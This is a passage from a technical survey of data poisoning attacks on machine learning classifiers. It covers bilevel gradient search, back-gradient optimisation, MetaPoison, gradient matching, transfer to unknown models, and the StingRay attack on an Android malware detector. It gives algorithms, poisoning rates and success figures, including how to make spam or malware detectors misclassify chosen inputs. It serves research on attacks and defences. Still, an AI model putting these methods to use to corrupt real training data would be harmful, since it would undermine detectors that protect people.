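The experiments also give the attacker control over the label. Biggio and colleagues describe this as an important practical limitation, because many systems get their labels from people the attacker does not control. A spammer can send any message, for example, but the recipient decides whether to mark it as spam. The search produces feature values, which the attacker has to turn into a real object. This is easy with images of digits because the features are the pixels. With email, the attacker has to write a message that the filter will convert into those feature values, a problem Biggio and colleagues leave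 open.

### How a 7 came to look like a 1

The search made the poisoned digits look more like other digits, although no one had programmed it to do so. When it started from a 7 labeled as a 1, the bottom of the 7 straightened until it resembled a 1. The lower part of a 9 became rounder, like an 8, and a 4 gained a ring of noise that made it look more like a 0. In their 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues observe that the altered images match people's intuition about which digits are easily confused.

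The search can produce this resemblance without any notion of shape. For a linear SVM, the gradient at each step is a weighted sum of images in the attacker's data, specifically the training images on the margin and the validation images that the model misclassifies or places inside the margin. Each step adds faint copies of some of these digits to the 7 and subtracts faint copies of others, so the new strokes come from real digits. The resemblance probably has to remain partial, because an ordinary 1 with the label 1 would usually lie beyond the margin and have no influence on the model.

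In this sense the search found the resemblance by itself. It found how to alter a particular 7, which a person designing a label flip would not attempt. But Biggio and colleagues had already chosen the pair of digits and the label. The data contained only two classes, so the 1s were the only other class the 7 could move towards. The experiment does not show whether the search would have chosen 1 as the best partner for 7 among all ten digits. The evidence for resemblance is also only a visual comparison of images before and after the attack, and nobody measured how close the poisoned 7 had come to a typical 1.

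The pair 4 and 0 is informative because the two digits are not obviously similar. Biggio and colleagues give one range of error rates for all three pairs, so the attack apparently worked on 4 and 0 too. If it had required the classes to resemble each other, this pair should have been much harder to poison.

In a later experiment, nobody chose which pair of digits to confuse. Muñoz-González and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier on 1,000 images of all ten digits. They copied random training images, changed their labels at random and used a program to alter the pixels. With up to 60 such points, less than 6% of the training set, the error rate almost doubled. Unaltered images with random wrong labels did much less harm. The search did not choose which digits to confuse either, because the labels were assigned at random and stayed fixed while the program altered the pixels.

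To make a model read 8s as 3s, Muñoz-González and colleagues took starting images from those two classes and swapped their labels. With at most 40 poisoning points, the model misclassified most 8s as 3s. An attacker who wants a specific error has to name the classes involved, but this states the goal and doesn't require studying the dataset. For an availability attack, random choices were enough to do serious damage on MNIST. Neither experiment tested whether a careful choice would have done more.

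### Local maxima

The loop starts from an initial poisoning point, moves it in the direction that does the victim more harm, and stops when no nearby point does more. The point it finds may be only a local maximum, meaning that some point further away would do more harm.

The least-squares example has this problem as soon as the attacker may use negative values. Suppose $x$ can lie anywhere between −3 and 3, and the label is again −1:

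| Starting $x$ | Final $x$ | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −3 | 0.184 |
| −0.5 | about −0.48 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.735 |

Every start above 0 leads to the best point, and every start below 0 leads to one of the other two. A search that starts at −0.5, for example, ends almost where it began and does practically no harm. If the attacker picks starts at random, one search has a 50% chance of finding the best point, and five searches have only about a 3% chance of all missing it. Restarting and keeping the best result therefore helps a lot.

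If the attacker had only one number to choose, they could try values across the whole range. Biggio and colleagues did something similar in two dimensions. They generated two clouds of points, then retrained an SVM with a poisoning point at positions throughout a square around the data and mapped the damage at each position. With a linear boundary, the search moved the poisoning point to the corner of the permitted area, because the damage kept growing with distance. With a curved boundary, it stopped at a local maximum that happened to give the highest error rate in the square. The search therefore did well in the cases they could check against a map, but an image with 784 pixels has too many dimensions to map this way.

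*Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* warns that the poisoning problem is not convex even when training is, so gradient ascent may reach only a local maximum that is worse than the best solution. The general bilevel problem is also NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time as the problems grow. According to Mehra and Hamm, this is true even when the outer objective is linear and the inner one is quadratic, which is about the simplest combination possible.

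*A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) tries to find the global maximum and prove that no other choice does more damage. It fixes the labels of the poisoning points and searches over their features, as most earlier attacks do. It then rewrites the problem so that a solver can calculate an upper limit on the damage that any choice of features can do. An attack that reaches this limit is provably the best one.

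Their formulation produced much tighter upper bounds within a fixed time limit than a more direct one, but proving that an attack was optimal remained difficult. They also report that earlier work on ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large parameters, proved optimality only for toy examples.

This makes failed attacks hard to interpret. Costa and colleagues tried ordinary local search on eight datasets, and it reduced the classifier's performance on most of them. When such a search does little damage, the dataset may resist poisoning, or the search may have stopped before reaching a more damaging point. A defender who sees no harm therefore knows only that the search found no serious attack from the starting points it used. The tighter ceilings could be more useful to defenders, because a low enough ceiling would rule out serious damage from any attack within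 the stated limits.

### Changing the whole training set

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, turned the method into a general framework. Instead of adding one point to cause as many errors as possible, their attacker can alter the entire training set to produce a model of their choice. If $D_0$ is the original training set and $D$ the altered one, the attacker solves

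$$\min_{D} \; R_A(\hat\theta_D) + E_A(D, D_0)$$

Here $\hat\theta_D$ is the model that results from training on $D$. The attacker's risk, $R_A$, measures how far that model is from the one they want. The effort, $E_A$, measures how much they changed the data, and is included because large changes are easier to notice. Mei and Zhu obtain the gradient by implicit differentiation, as before, and work out the details for SVMs, logistic regression and linear regression. Because the framework requires a convex training problem and changes that can vary continuously, Mei and Zhu leave attacks that alter class labels to future work.

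For the classifiers, they compared the search with simpler ways of reaching the same target model:

| Data | Goal | Effort with search | Effort with simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 wines | Make alcohol the only feature that seems to predict quality | 370 | 515 |
| 4,601 emails | Make a spam filter ignore the word "credit" | 232 | 390 |

For the wines, the simpler method moved each example just far enough to fit the target model with no loss. For the emails, it set the frequency of "credit" to zero in every message. The search instead lowered the frequency in spam and raised it in legitimate mail. A person who knew the goal might well have guessed those directions, but would have had trouble working out how much to change the frequency in each of 4,601 messages.

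These figures are not comparable with the poisoning rates in the digit experiments, because Mei and Zhu's attacker could change the features of every training example. The attacker also knew the full learning algorithm. Mei and Zhu call their attacks "optimal" in the title, but, as Costa and colleagues point out, they did not certify the attack on logistic regression as a global optimum.

The search finds a way to reach a target model, but a person has to define the target. Mei and Zhu chose their own goals, which they call fictitious but illustrative. They decided, for example, that "credit" was a word worth hiding from the spam filter. A real attacker would need some reason to think that the filter relied on that word, which could come from a trained model's parameters or from general knowledge of spam.

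Their last experiment uses records of how many days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. The original data shows a decline of about 0.1 days per year, and the attacker wants to hide this warming trend by changing the recorded numbers. The problem is simple enough to solve with a formula instead of an iterative search.

The best attack depends on how the attacker defines effort. If effort is the sum of the squared changes, the best attack changes almost every year's record slightly. With a slope of exactly −0.1, the required change is 0.1 days for each year of distance from 1950, so no record changes by more than five days. If effort is the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack changes only the final year's record, by about 172 days. Both attacks flatten the trend completely, but a reader of the records would probably notice only the second.

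## Extending the search to neural networks

For a model with $p$ parameters, inverting the Hessian in the gradient formula takes time proportional to $p^3$, and storing it takes memory proportional to $p^2$. Logistic regression on the ten MNIST digits has 7,850 parameters, so its Hessian has about 62 million entries, which a laptop can handle. Muñoz-González and colleagues also wanted to attack a convolutional network, the usual kind of neural network for images, with more than 450,000 parameters. Its Hessian's roughly 200 billion entries would fill about 800 gigabytes, and inverting it would take almost 200,000 times as long. The program would have to repeat the inversion every time it moved a poisoning point.

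Some of this cost is avoidable. The formula needs only the product of the inverse Hessian and one vector, $\nabla_w L$, so the program can look for the vector $v$ that satisfies

$$(\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L})\, v = \nabla_w L$$

An iterative method can find $v$ by multiplying the Hessian by a series of trial vectors. The program can approximate each product by comparing the training gradient at two nearby settings of the parameters, so it never has to construct the full Hessian. But the formula assumes that training has reached an exact minimum. People usually stop training a neural network well before that, so the gradient the formula gives may be too inaccurate to use.

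### Working back through a short training run

Muñoz-González and colleagues dropped the assumption by using back-gradient optimisation, a technique that other researchers had developed for tuning the settings of learning algorithms. Training by gradient descent is a series of small updates with step size $\eta$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(x_c, w_t)$$

Each training update depends smoothly on the poisoning point $x_c$, so the program can make $T$ updates, measure the validation loss, and apply the chain rule backward through the updates. This gives the gradient of the validation loss with respect to $x_c$ for a model trained for $T$ steps, whether or not that model has reached a minimum.

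The naive way to do this is to store the parameters after every update, which takes too much memory for a large network. Back-gradient optimisation keeps only the final parameters and recovers the earlier ones by running training in reverse, adding back what each update subtracted. Its running time is proportional to $T$.

The least-squares example from the previous section gives an idea of how many steps are enough. With the poisoning point at $x = 1$, the exact slope of the validation loss was 0.259. If training starts from $w = 0$ with a step size of 0.05, differentiating through the updates gives:

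| Training steps | $w$ | Slope of the validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.560 | 0.194 |
| 3 | 0.624 | 0.226 |
| 5 | 0.660 | 0.250 |
| Full training | 0.667 | 0.259 |

After one step the slope is less than half its true value, but it has the right sign, so the program would move the point in the right direction. This is an easy case, because the model has one parameter and training converges quickly. Training a network can end at many different sets of parameters, and the early steps of one run may predict them poorly.

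### Two attacks on digits and one on a network

For the MNIST attacks described earlier, Muñoz-González and colleagues differentiated through 60 training steps. In both, the victim was logistic regression, so the results are not yet evidence about neural networks. The attacker specified very different things in the two cases:

| | Errors of any kind | 8s misread as 3s |
|---|---|---|
| Starting images | Random digits | Random 3s and 8s |
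| Labels of the poison | Random | Swapped between 3 and 8 |
| Validation data | All digits, correctly labelled | Only 8s, labelled as 3s |
| Poisoning rate | Under 6% | Under 4% |
| Result | Overall error almost doubled | Error on 8s rose from about 20% to 50% |

In the general attack, errors rose by a similar amount across the ten classes, although 5s were easier to poison than most. In the 8-to-3 attack, errors on 3s rose slightly as a side effect. Muñoz-González and colleagues say most of the 8s were misclassified, but the error rate on them was 50%. The clean model was also weak, since it was trained on only about 100 examples of each digit.

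A very small neural network with ten hidden neurons, trained on 100 emails, reached an error rate of up to 25% on a spam task when the attacker controlled 15% of the data. Two linear classifiers reached 30% under the same attack.

The convolutional network was much harder to damage. To keep the computation manageable, the experiment used only the digits 1, 5 and 6 and added ten poisoning points to 1,000 training images. The network's error rate rose slightly, but not significantly. The same attack on logistic regression raised the error rate from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it only to 2.1%. Poison designed for logistic regression had no effect on the network, and poison designed for the network harmed logistic regression about as much as random label flips did.

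Muñoz-González and colleagues cautiously concluded that deep networks seemed more resilient, at least when the poisoning rate was below 1%. But their experiment could not rule out that the search had failed to find good poison, and it used only five random splits of the data.

### Looking ahead two steps

Huang and colleagues blamed the search, arguing that a gradient computed through a long training run accumulates numerical error and fits the poison too closely to that run. The victim's network will start from different random parameters and train on the data in a different order, so the attacker needs poison that works on average over many possible runs.

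Their method, MetaPoison, also has a narrower goal than general damage. It tries to make the victim give one chosen target image, $x_t$, the wrong label $y_{adv}$. Starting from a partly trained surrogate network with parameters $\theta_0$, it takes two ordinary training steps on the clean images $X_c$ and the poisoned images $X_p$:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{train}(X_c \cup X_p;\, \theta_0)$$

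$$\theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{train}(X_c \cup X_p;\, \theta_1)$$

It then checks how close the network has come to giving the target the wrong label, and adjusts the poisoned pixels to bring it closer:

$$X_p \leftarrow X_p - \beta \nabla_{X_p} \mathcal{L}_{adv}(x_t, y_{adv};\, \theta_2)$$

A projection step limits changes in brightness to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 and tightly restricts shifts in colour.

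The program does this for 24 surrogate networks at once. Their training is staggered, so one has just started while another has been through the data more than twenty times. The program averages the attacker's loss over all 24 before it changes any pixels. It then trains each network for one more epoch (a full pass through the data) and restarts any that have finished the training schedule from new random parameters. It updates the pixels 60 times in this way. Crafting 500 poisoned images took about six hours on one graphics processor (GPU).

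Huang and colleagues tested these choices one at a time. Poison crafted on a single surrogate was ineffective, and success levelled off at around 24 surrogates. Restarting the networks raised the success rate from 51% to 60%. Looking one step ahead gave worse poison, but two to nine steps worked about equally well. The variety of surrogates therefore mattered more than how closely the program followed any one of them.

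Two training steps are too few to change the network's answer. In one test, poisoned frog images were meant to get an airplane classified as a frog. The attacker's loss two steps ahead fell from about 9 to about 4 over the first 25 updates, then levelled off without reaching zero, where the label would have changed. Each batch of poison gives the network only a small push, but the victim trains for thousands of steps and the pushes add up. The poison kept getting more effective in fully trained victims up to 200 updates, even though the attacker's loss had stopped falling. An attacker therefore can't judge the poison by that loss and has to train complete models to find out how well it works.

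The search may also miss the best poison. Huang and colleagues altered 500 dog images with six different random seeds and trained 300 victim models on each version. The results were almost identical, so the search was consistent. But the attack worked better when they altered 5,000 dog images together and included only the same 500 altered images in the victim's training data. The first search therefore hadn't found the best way to alter those 500 images, either because it had stopped at a local optimum or because the two-step loss was a poor measure of the final damage.

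### Comparison with feature collision

The main rival in 2020 was feature collision, which Shafahi and colleagues had introduced two years earlier. If $f(x)$ is the list of features that the network extracts from a picture, the attacker takes a base image $x_b$ from the class that the target should be mistaken for, and looks for

$$x_p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert f(x) - f(x_t) \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert x - x_b \rVert^2$$

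The first term moves the poison close to the target in the features, while the second keeps it looking like the base image.

This takes little computation because the attacker doesn't have to simulate the victim's training. But the attacker needs to know $f$, and $f$ has to stay roughly the same after the poison is added. Both conditions can hold in fine-tuning, where the victim starts with a pretrained network. If the victim trains from scratch, the features the attacker aimed at do not exist yet.

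Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10. In fine-tuning, MetaPoison succeeded every time with about 25 poisoned images out of 50,000. Feature collision needed many more, and worked only if the attacker also overlaid the target on each poisoned image at 30% opacity. When the victim trained a network from scratch to recognise dogs and birds, feature collision never succeeded at any poisoning rate they tried.

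MetaPoison succeeded against networks trained from scratch. The experiments used ten target images for each pair of classes and six victim networks per target. At a poisoning rate of 1%, between 40% and 90% of the attacks worked, depending on the network and the pair. Even one altered dog image occasionally changed the label a network gave to a bird image.

Poison transferred unevenly between architectures. Poison crafted on ResNet20, a fairly modern network, succeeded more than 70% of the time on two others, but poison crafted on the older VGG13 succeeded much less often on ResNet20. The choice of surrogate therefore matters when the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture. The success rate fell only somewhat when the victim used a different learning rate or batch size, or randomly cropped and mirrored the training images.

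Huang and colleagues also uploaded the ResNet20 poison to Google Cloud AutoML. They trained 20 models there, two for each of ten birds. When 0.5% of the images were poisoned, the service labelled the chosen bird as a dog more than 15% of the time, a much lower rate than on networks they trained themselves.

### Class pairs and individual images

The main experiments used dogs against birds and frogs against airplanes because earlier work had used those pairs. To check that they were not unusually easy, Huang and colleagues ran the attack on all 100 combinations of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The attack could succeed with every combination, and the two standard pairs were about average. Trucks were both the hardest targets and the least effective poison, while frogs were the easiest targets. (Ten of the combinations pair a class with itself, where success is trivial.)

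An attack like this doesn't require anyone to find look-alike classes, but the test made things easy for the attacker. To save computation, Huang and colleagues used a tenth of CIFAR-10 and a poisoning rate of 10%. In a balanced dataset with ten classes, 10% of the data is an entire class, so the attacker was altering essentially every image of a dog, or every image of a frog, in the victim's training set. Huang and colleagues also trained only ten victim models for each pair, too few to rank similar pairs reliably.

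Huang and colleagues attacked 20 airplane images with poisoned frog images and found that the success rate varied widely from one airplane to another. They concluded that success depends more on the particular image than on the pair of classes. This limits what an attacker could gain from studying the classes by eye. It also weakens the claim that the search works on any target, because an attacker who needs one specific photograph misclassified can't switch to an easier one.

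These tests are narrow evidence for the claim about any dataset, because they vary the classes and targets but all use CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues did try one other dataset, of about 2,000 dog and fish photographs. A single poisoned dog photograph was enough for all ten fish they targeted, but the victim retrained only the last layer of an existing network, which makes the attack much easier.

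### Matching gradients

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Witches' Brew* that MetaPoison needs as much computation as nearly 9,000 epochs of ordinary training. They estimated that using it on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, would take more than 500 days on one GPU. Their own method took less than four GPU-hours.

The obvious way to get an otter classified as a Labrador is to add its photograph to the training set with the label "Labrador". Training would then push the network's parameters in a direction that makes it more likely to give the otter that label. A clean-label attacker can't mislabel the otter, but can alter correctly labeled photographs of real Labradors so that training on them pushes the parameters in the same direction.

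Let $g_t$ be the training gradient for the mislabelled target and $g_p$ the sum of the gradients for the altered images. The program minimises

$$\mathcal{B} = 1 - \frac{\langle g_t, g_p \rangle}{\lVert g_t \rVert \, \lVert g_p \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so $\mathcal{B}$ is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Suppose a model has two parameters and the target's gradient is (1, 2). One altered image has the gradient (2, 0), with a cosine of 0.45, and another has (0, 4), with a cosine of 0.89. Their sum is (2, 4), with a cosine of 1, so together the two images push training in the same direction as the mislabelled otter, although neither does so alone.

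The program does these calculations on one clean, fully trained network whose parameters stay fixed. It runs 250 steps from each of eight random starting points and keeps the set of images with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$. Only the target and the images being altered enter the calculation directly. The rest of the training data affects it only through the trained network, and for ImageNet the attacker can download such a network. In a small test, the attack still worked in four of five runs when the attacker's network and the victim's were each trained on a random half of the data.

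Geiping and colleagues proved that if the two gradients stay sufficiently aligned throughout the victim's training, and its steps are small enough, training will also reduce the attacker's loss. But the program aligns the gradients for only one setting of the parameters, so the alignment is not guaranteed to last. When they trained a victim from scratch, the alignment stayed positive on average with the poison and turned negative without it.

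They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 1%:

| Method | Six-layer network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86% | 90% |
| MetaPoison | 35% | 43% |
| Feature collision | 53% | 1% |

The figures come from ten randomly chosen cases, and the comparison is not quite even. On the six-layer network, MetaPoison was allowed only half the pixel change of the other methods, because it had done worse with the larger limit. Its designers had also tuned it for smaller changes combined with shifts in colour. Still, feature collision beat it on the simpler network, even though the victim trained from scratch. Geiping and colleagues ran feature collision inside their own framework, which also randomly crops and mirrors the images while crafting the poison. Their own attack succeeded 91% of the time when both attacker and victim cropped and mirrored the images, but 33%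 of the time when only the victim did.

Gradient matching is also a hand-crafted heuristic by the standard that Huang and colleagues applied to feature collision. Its designers replaced the inner training problem with a simpler objective that they expected to have a similar effect. The more literal attempt to solve the bilevel problem was slower and less successful, so success still depended a good deal on human insight. But that insight was about how networks learn, and the attacker could apply it without studying the pictures.

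The ImageNet results support this. Geiping and colleagues drew the class pairs at random, so the attacks included making burritos pass for plungers and jackfruit for spider webs, pairs no one would choose for their resemblance. With 0.05% of the data poisoned and brightness changes of at most 8, the attack on ResNet-18 succeeded in eight of ten cases (80%), with one victim per case.

The poisoning rate understates the attacker's power. Huang and colleagues point out that in a balanced dataset with 1,000 classes, each class is only 0.1% of the data. Since all the poison comes from one class, poisoning 0.05% of the dataset means altering about half of that class's images.

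The method was less effective on Google Cloud AutoML. Geiping and colleagues tried one case, the otter, with a poisoning rate of 0.1% and a limit on brightness changes four times as large. "Labrador" was among the model's five most likely labels in all five runs but ranked first in only one.

### How much depends on the experimental set-up

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because the victim models were trained in different ways. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) recreated the original tests of several attacks, then changed one condition at a time. The attacks included feature collision and convex polytope, a variant of feature collision that surrounds the target's features with those of several poisoned images.

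| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 92% | 88% |
| More usual training, with cropping and mirroring | 51% | 12% |
| Brightness changes of at most 8 | 7% | 80% |
| Victim with a different architecture | 4% | 16% |
| Mirrored copy of the target photograph | 7% | 40% |

(For convex polytope under more usual training, the paper's main text gives 19% instead of 12%.) The last row matters for physical objects because an attacker who wants a camera to misclassify a particular car can't know exactly which photograph the camera will take, and mirroring the photograph was enough to defeat most feature-collision attacks.

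They also varied the size of the dataset while keeping the poisoning rate at 1%. As the training set grew from 500 images to 50,000, the success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%, while that of one backdoor attack rose from 6% to 92%. The poisoning rate alone is therefore not enough to predict the damage, even for the same attack on images from the same collection.

Choosing the pair of classes at random had a modest effect on success in Schwarzschild and colleagues' experiments, though they call the change dramatic. Feature collision succeeded 80% of the time on the pair from its original paper and 92% on random pairs, and for convex polytope the rates were 83% and 88%. The original pairs were not unusually easy, and the differences are small compared with those caused by training and architecture.

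None of the attacks in these sensitivity tests solves the bilevel problem, and Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test MetaPoison. They did include gradient matching in a standard benchmark with random targets, brightness changes of at most 8 and victims trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded 26% of the time on average, while no other attack reached 3%. Its success rate was 45% on ResNet-18, the architecture the attacker had used, but only 8% on VGG11. Geiping and colleagues later raised the VGG11 figure to 35% by crafting the poison on a mixture of architectures, but the mixture included VGG11.

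The ranking changed on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Gradient matching succeeded 32% of the time, but Bullseye Polytope, another descendant of feature collision, reached 44%, up from 2% on CIFAR-10. With only 25 trials, the gap between 32% and 44% could be chance, but the rise from 2% to 44% is too large for that. The benchmark used a different network for each dataset, so the dataset may not be the only cause of the rise. Even so, an attacker can't assume that the best method on one dataset will be the best on another.

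Schwarzschild and colleagues also estimated how much of a class one attacker might realistically control. They searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The most common source supplied between 5 and 14 images, depending on the class. If someone built a 1,000-class dataset from such searches, an attacker who controlled a tenth of one class would poison 0.01% of the data, a fifth of the rate in the ImageNet result above.

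### General damage is harder

The successful attacks on deep networks all aim at specific targets. When Huang and colleagues changed MetaPoison's objective to cause as many errors as possible, the error rate rose by only a few percentage points. They attribute this to the poison having to satisfy a separate constraint for every image in a held-out set, instead of one.

Geiping and colleagues had the same difficulty with far fewer targets. At a poisoning rate of 1%, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time with one target, 65% with two and 36% with four. With 16 targets and a poisoning rate of 4%, it succeeded on each target 18% of the time. The targets shared a class but had little else in common, so poison that worked on one did little for the others.

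Linear models differ from deep networks because an attacker can affect many inputs at once by shifting one boundary. The attack that nearly doubled errors on MNIST worked this way, and neither back-gradient optimisation nor MetaPoison had nearly as large an effect on a deep network. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) directly addressed the harder problem of causing widespread errors in deep networks. Lu and colleagues returned to this problem in 2024 with work on pre-trained feature extractors, which many victims now use instead of training from scratch.

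In 2025, Xu and colleagues were still asking whether targeted attacks are as effective as researchers think. In 2026, Costa and colleagues computed upper limits on damage for logistic regression, so those limits don't rule out a stronger attack on a neural network.

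## Attacking without the victim's data or model

In nearly all the attacks described so far, the attacker had the victim's training data, which an outsider rarely has. If similar data can replace it, an attacker can run the whole search in private and submit only the finished poison. Direct evidence that it can is limited, because many transfer experiments replace the model but still give the attacker the victim's data.

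### Four kinds of knowledge

Muñoz-González and colleagues use a symbol for each of the four kinds of knowledge that Biggio and Roli list:

$$\theta = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, \mathcal{M}, w)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, $\mathcal{X}$ the features, $\mathcal{M}$ the learning algorithm (including its loss) and $w$ the trained parameters. A hat marks anything the attacker must replace. If the attacker knows the algorithm but has only similar data, they work with $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, \mathcal{M}, \hat w)$. If they have the data, perhaps because it is public, but don't know the algorithm, they work with $(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, \hat{\mathcal{M}}, \hat w)$.

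A poisoner loses little by not knowing the model parameters $w$, because the search retrains the model as it goes and so computes its own parameters from the data and the algorithm.

Replacing the data can matter much more, because the Hessian and the validation loss both depend on it. Even the amount of data matters. In the earlier least-squares example, an attacker who rehearsed on the two clean points and then attacked a victim with 100 copies of each would have put the poison in the right place but overestimated the damage by a factor of more than a thousand.

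The best position for a poisoned point can change with the learning algorithm, because a distant point that does great harm under squared loss may do little under another loss.

Muñoz-González and colleagues assume that both kinds of attacker know the features. This is reasonable for images, where the features are usually the pixels, but the maker of a malware detector can keep its features secret.

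### Replacing the algorithm

In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues ran what they believed were the first transfer tests for poisoning, using two datasets called Spambase and Ransomware. Spambase contains 4,601 emails, each described by 54 yes-or-no features that record whether particular words appear. Ransomware contains 549 harmless programs and 530 samples of malware that encrypts people's files for ransom. Its 400 yes-or-no features record things like the system functions a program calls and the files it changes.

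The experiments used 100 examples from each dataset to train three models: logistic regression, Adaline (a linear classifier with squared loss) and the small neural network from the previous section. The attacker added up to 20 poisoning points and measured the damage on 400 other examples. When the attacker knew the algorithm, the network made slightly fewer errors than the linear models on Spambase (25% against 30%), but on Ransomware it seemed as vulnerable as they were.

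Next, the attacker crafted poison on one model and used it against the other two. Poison from one linear model did about as much harm to the other linear model as to the one it was crafted on. It did less, but still noticeable, harm to the network. Poison from the network did much less harm to the linear models. An attacker who doesn't know the algorithm would therefore do better with a linear surrogate, at least against models this small.

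In all these tests, the attacker had the victim's exact 100 training examples. The results are good evidence that an attacker doesn't need to know the algorithm, but they don't show whether having only similar data would be enough. The poisoning rate was also high, since the 20 added points made up a sixth of the enlarged training set.

### What makes poison transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, looked for properties that predict how well an attack will transfer. Let $\nabla L$ be the victim's own bilevel gradient, which measures how its validation loss responds when a poisoning point moves. The attacker can't compute this, so the program moves the point a distance $\varepsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient instead. For a small move, the victim's validation loss rises by about

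$$\Delta \approx \varepsilon \, \lVert \nabla L \rVert \cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients.

Suppose the victim's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. An attacker with full knowledge adds 0.5 to the loss. If a surrogate's gradient is (4, 3), its cosine with the victim's gradient is 0.96, so the surrogate's poison adds 0.48. If the surrogate's gradient is instead (4, −3), it is at right angles to the victim's, and the poison adds nothing.

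The formula contains two of their three predictors. The length of the victim's gradient limits the damage any attacker can do with a small move, and the cosine, which they call gradient alignment, determines how much of that damage an attacker can do using a surrogate. The third predictor is how much the surrogate's loss changes when the attacker trains it on a different sample from the same source. If the loss changes a lot, the best poisoning point for the attacker's sample may be a poor one for the victim's.

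They tested the predictors on MNIST 8s and 9s and on photographs of famous people. The surrogates were linear and nonlinear SVMs, logistic regression and ridge classifiers, each with either strong or weak regularisation, which penalises large parameters to keep a model simpler. For the digits, they trained the victim models on 500 images and added poison until it made up 20% of the training set.

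Weakly regularised victims were easier to poison. The best surrogate usually had about the same level of regularisation as the victim, although strongly regularised logistic and ridge surrogates seemed to transfer better to linear victims. Alignment also correlated with how much of the damage transferred to the victim. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were quite robust. Neural networks were also quite robust when the poison came from a strongly regularised linear surrogate, possibly because a flexible model can fit a few strange digits without changing its other predictions.

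Poison crafted on a surrogate sometimes did more harm than poison crafted on the victim. This can happen because the search doesn't always find the best point, and a smoother surrogate can help it get past a poor local maximum.

An attacker can't measure alignment in practice, because that requires the victim's gradient. Demontis and colleagues recommend finding out how strongly the victim regularises its model and training a surrogate to match. The attacker then has to do some research into the model, but doesn't have to look for promising classes or examples.

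In their evasion tests, Demontis and colleagues also found that an attacker needs only a small amount of similar data. The surrogates learned from images the victim had never used, and strongly regularised ones worked about as well with a fifth of those images. The paper doesn't mention giving the surrogates separate training data in the poisoning tests, so this finding may not apply to poisoning.

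### Hidden features and unfamiliar data

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, varied the attacker's data and features as well as the algorithm. Their attack, StingRay, is targeted and clean-label, and it uses a simpler procedure than bilevel search. To get a particular malicious Android app past a malware detector, the program does the following:

1. Pick a harmless app whose features are close to those of the malicious one.
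2. Copy some of the malicious app's features into it, about ten in these tests.
3. Retrain the attacker's surrogate with the altered app included.
4. Repeat until the surrogate classifies the malicious app as harmless or the attacker runs out of budget.

The victim was a reconstruction of Drebin, a published detector that uses a linear SVM and 545,333 features. Suciu and colleagues simulated 1,717 attacks at each level of knowledge, with at most 425 poisoned apps, or 0.5% of the training set.

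| What the attacker has | Success on the surrogate | Success on the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | 50% | 50% |
| 60% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| 20% of the features | 79% | 3% |
| Default SVM settings instead of the victim's | 38% | 35% |
| 8,514 of the victim's training apps (10%) | 69% | 27% |
| 8,514 other apps from the same distribution | 53% | 21% |

Hiding features protected the victim best. It also misled the attacker, because most attacks worked in rehearsal and then failed.

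The last two rows come closest to directly testing whether similar data is good enough. With samples of the same size, using other apps instead of the victim's lowered the success rate by only six percentage points. But even with a much larger sample of about 44,000 other apps, the success rate stayed below 30%, compared with 50% for an attacker who had the victim's whole training set. Suciu and colleagues think the altered apps depend on other apps in the training set, including the harmless originals, which this victim might not have. If so, the drop in success could be smaller for methods that rely less on particular examples.

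StingRay was less sensitive to missing knowledge on CIFAR-10. With full knowledge it succeeded 70% of the time, and hiding the network's architecture lowered the rate by only a few percentage points. An attacker who couldn't see the outer 66% of each image did about as well as one with full knowledge. An attacker who had four-fifths of the victim's training images, with new images in place of the rest, still succeeded more than 60% of the time. The set-up favoured the attacker, however, because the victim was updating a trained network on batches in which at least one image in eight was poisoned.

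Suciu and colleagues separately limited the attacker's leverage, their term for which features the attacker can change. When StingRay could change only the features in an app's manifest, a file that lists details such as the permissions the app requests, its success rate on Drebin fell from 50% to 32%. In another test, against a model that predicted which organisations would suffer data breaches, the attack succeeded 63% of the time when the attacker could influence many of the features and 5% when they could influence only a few.

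To check whether the poison would get the label the attacker wanted, they also built altered Android apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. For 11,847 of these apps, VirusTotal had rated the original harmless, and it gave 89% of the altered versions the same rating. This is encouraging for attackers who can't choose labels themselves. However, a search over feature values can easily produce examples that nobody can build. Nearly a quarter of the apps they set out to build never became valid files, because the detector's feature names didn't always correspond to entries in a manifest.

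### Searching by queries alone

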